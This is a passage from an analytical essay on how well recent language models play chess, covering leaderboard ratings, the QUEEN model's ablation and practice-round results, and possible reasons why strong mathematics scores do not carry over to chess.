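The case for a new kind of thinking is still weakest on equivalent positions. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model that reasoned in the rotation test by Hu and colleagues, and it failed. GPT-5 at moderate effort did much better than earlier models on scattered boards, but nobody has published results for it on the rotation test.

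### From 2025 to late 2026

Google's models made their largest gain in November 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released that June, is rated 345 on the Lichess-based leaderboard, and Gemini 3 Pro at high effort is rated 1963. The share of legal first attempts rose from 92.8% to 99.7%. Under the lenient formula, that increase would raise the share of finished games from 21% to 99%.

When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of legal moves, it was rated 401 points below Maia-1100, which would be about 1227 on the leaderboard. This suggests that roughly half of the gain from 345 to 1963, or a little more, came from making legal moves and the rest from making better ones. The estimate assumes that rating differences mean the same on both scales, and the two tests may have run the model with different amounts of reasoning.

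The top ratings changed little in the year after that leap. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon are all rated between 2020 and 2250 at medium or high effort, and their margins of error overlap. Carbon may be more efficient, however. At low effort it is rated 2150 and costs 15 cents per game, while Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort is rated 2178 and costs nearly four dollars per game.

Krakauer and colleagues would find the cost more interesting than the rating, because they distinguish having many capabilities from being intelligent, which they associate with solving problems faster and with fewer resources. A model that needs less reasoning to play equally well comes closer to being intelligent in this sense. But prices depend on hardware and business decisions as well as on how much a model writes, and Carbon played only ten games at low effort.

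OpenAI's improvement is easier to interpret. At medium effort, GPT-5 is rated 1085 and GPT-6 Astra 1864. All of GPT-5's first attempts were legal, so the gain must come from better legal moves. GPT-6 Astra may look further ahead, judge positions better or recognise more patterns, but the rating alone isn't enough to determine which, and nobody has published its results on scattered or rotated boards. The newest models that Pleiss and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and more than half of their moves on scattered boards were illegal.

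### Queen and the removal test

QUEEN, the Princeton model that explains its moves, is rated 2697 on the Lichess scale, close to the median grandmaster's 2730. That rating alone doesn't show that a small language model has learned to reason like a grandmaster. We know much more about where QUEEN's strength came from than we do for a commercial model.

Bhaskar and colleagues connected a general language model with 3 billion parameters to a Leela network with 240 million. They first trained the connection on questions about where the pieces stood and which moves were possible, then on the same questions about the position up to eight moves later. The model learned to recommend and explain moves only after this training.

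To see what each part contributed, they built two reduced versions and tested them before the seven rounds of practice that made QUEEN strong.

| Version, before the seven rounds | Rating | Sound first moves in tactical positions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Leela network replaced by a list of the pieces | 514 | 9.7% |
| Leela network kept, questions about the board skipped | 514 | 1.3% |

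QUEEN's rating of 2697 belongs to the finished model and the 514 to a reduced version of the early one, so the gap between them doesn't show the effect of removing the Leela network. The 514 is also imprecise, because both reduced versions lost all 32 of their games, against opponents rated from 1978 to 2865, and a player who loses every game could have any rating below some limit. Reducing the early model therefore lowered its rating by at least about 1,200 points, but the test can't show how much more.

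The piece list gave the reduced model the complete position, so the model failed because it lacked Leela's information about what the position means. The second removal shows that this information was useless until the language model had learned to interpret it. Neither result shows whether a larger language model, or one with much more chess training, could do without the network.

QUEEN then gained 915 points over the seven rounds without any new component. By the rating formula, the finished model should score 99.5% against the early one. We know this gain came from repeated practice, with Stockfish filtering the examples, but the same gap between two commercial releases would lead people to talk of a new kind of mind.

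The practice didn't have to start from a stronger language model's explanations. In another version, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations with ones that a program assembled from templates. That version started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, compared with 2346 for QUEEN at the same stage.

Stronger play also didn't bring better explanations of chess ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the explanations from 1 to 5 on how well they used concepts such as forks and pins and avoided invented facts. QUEEN scored 2.76 and Sol scored 3.61, although QUEEN's chess rating is more than 600 points higher than Sol's. Sol may favour its own style, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored higher than QUEEN, at 3.30.

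### Near-perfect mathematics and club-level chess

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that challenge specialists. The same model has an estimated FIDE rating of 1763 at high effort on the Lichess-based leaderboard. A player with that rating would score between 1% and 2% against one rated 2500, the usual threshold for the grandmaster title.

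The two numbers measure success differently. Each mathematics problem needs one correct final answer, and an error along the way doesn't matter if the model corrects it. In chess the model has to commit to a move on every turn. If GPT-6 Astra found a sound move 97.6% of the time, it would play 40 moves without a mistake in only 38% of its games.

GPT-6 Astra may also have thought much less about each move than about each mathematics problem. Its recorded cost on the leaderboard is at least $1.58 per game, which buys about 32,000 output tokens at OpenAI's standard price, or 800 per move in a 40-move game. GPT-5 at moderate effort wrote more than four times as much for a single move in a well-known opening. The cost records are incomplete, so GPT-6 Astra may have written considerably more than 800 tokens per move.

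Even so, we might expect a model that can solve such difficult mathematics to calculate a few moves ahead more reliably. At least three things could explain why it doesn't.

A language model may play chess poorly because it has had too little chess training. *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) reports that language models with only 28 million and 125 million parameters learned from examples of chess moves to propose legal moves and find some checks and checkmates, and that they improved with more examples. QUEEN's seven rounds of practice also show how much training can add once a model has the right foundation. But when Dongyoon Hwang and colleagues rewarded language models for good chess moves in 2025, the models stopped improving far below expert level. According to Pleiss and colleagues, Hwang's group suspected that the models understood chess too poorly to begin with.

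Another possible problem is that GPT-6 Astra loses track of the boards it imagines while looking ahead. Losing track of the current position can't be the main problem, because the leaderboard supplies that position on every turn and 99.5% of the model's first attempts are legal. After training on questions about the board, QUEEN was 99.0% accurate about possible moves and attacks in the current position and 96.1% accurate after further moves. At that rate, a player who consults several imagined boards before each move would often get at least one fact wrong. Researchers could test this in GPT-6 Astra by showing it the correct board after every line it considers. A large gain would suggest that tracking is the problem, while a small gain would suggest poor judgment or a failure to consider the right replies.

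The remaining possibility is that the model's skills are narrow, so learning to prove theorems does little to improve its chess. Human expertise is often narrow too, so narrow skill is not a sign of a nonhuman way of thinking. A brilliant mathematician who seldom plays chess will lose to a good club player, and a chess master's memory for positions from real games hardly helps with randomly placed pieces.

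Two results count against a very strict version of this view. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months before GPT-6 Astra, solved 83.0% of the same mathematics problems and has a chess rating of 1587, so the two abilities improved together. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in a test setup that OpenAI had adjusted. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, so a model with only separately memorised skills should have done badly on it.

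A larger version of the blogger's tournament would help separate the explanations. If GPT-6 Astra plays an invented variant about as well as people who have just learned it, but loses to experienced players at ordinary chess, the likely cause of those losses would be too little chess training. If beginners also beat it at the variant, even when it is shown the correct board after every imagined move, it would be harder to argue that it only needs to train on more chess games.
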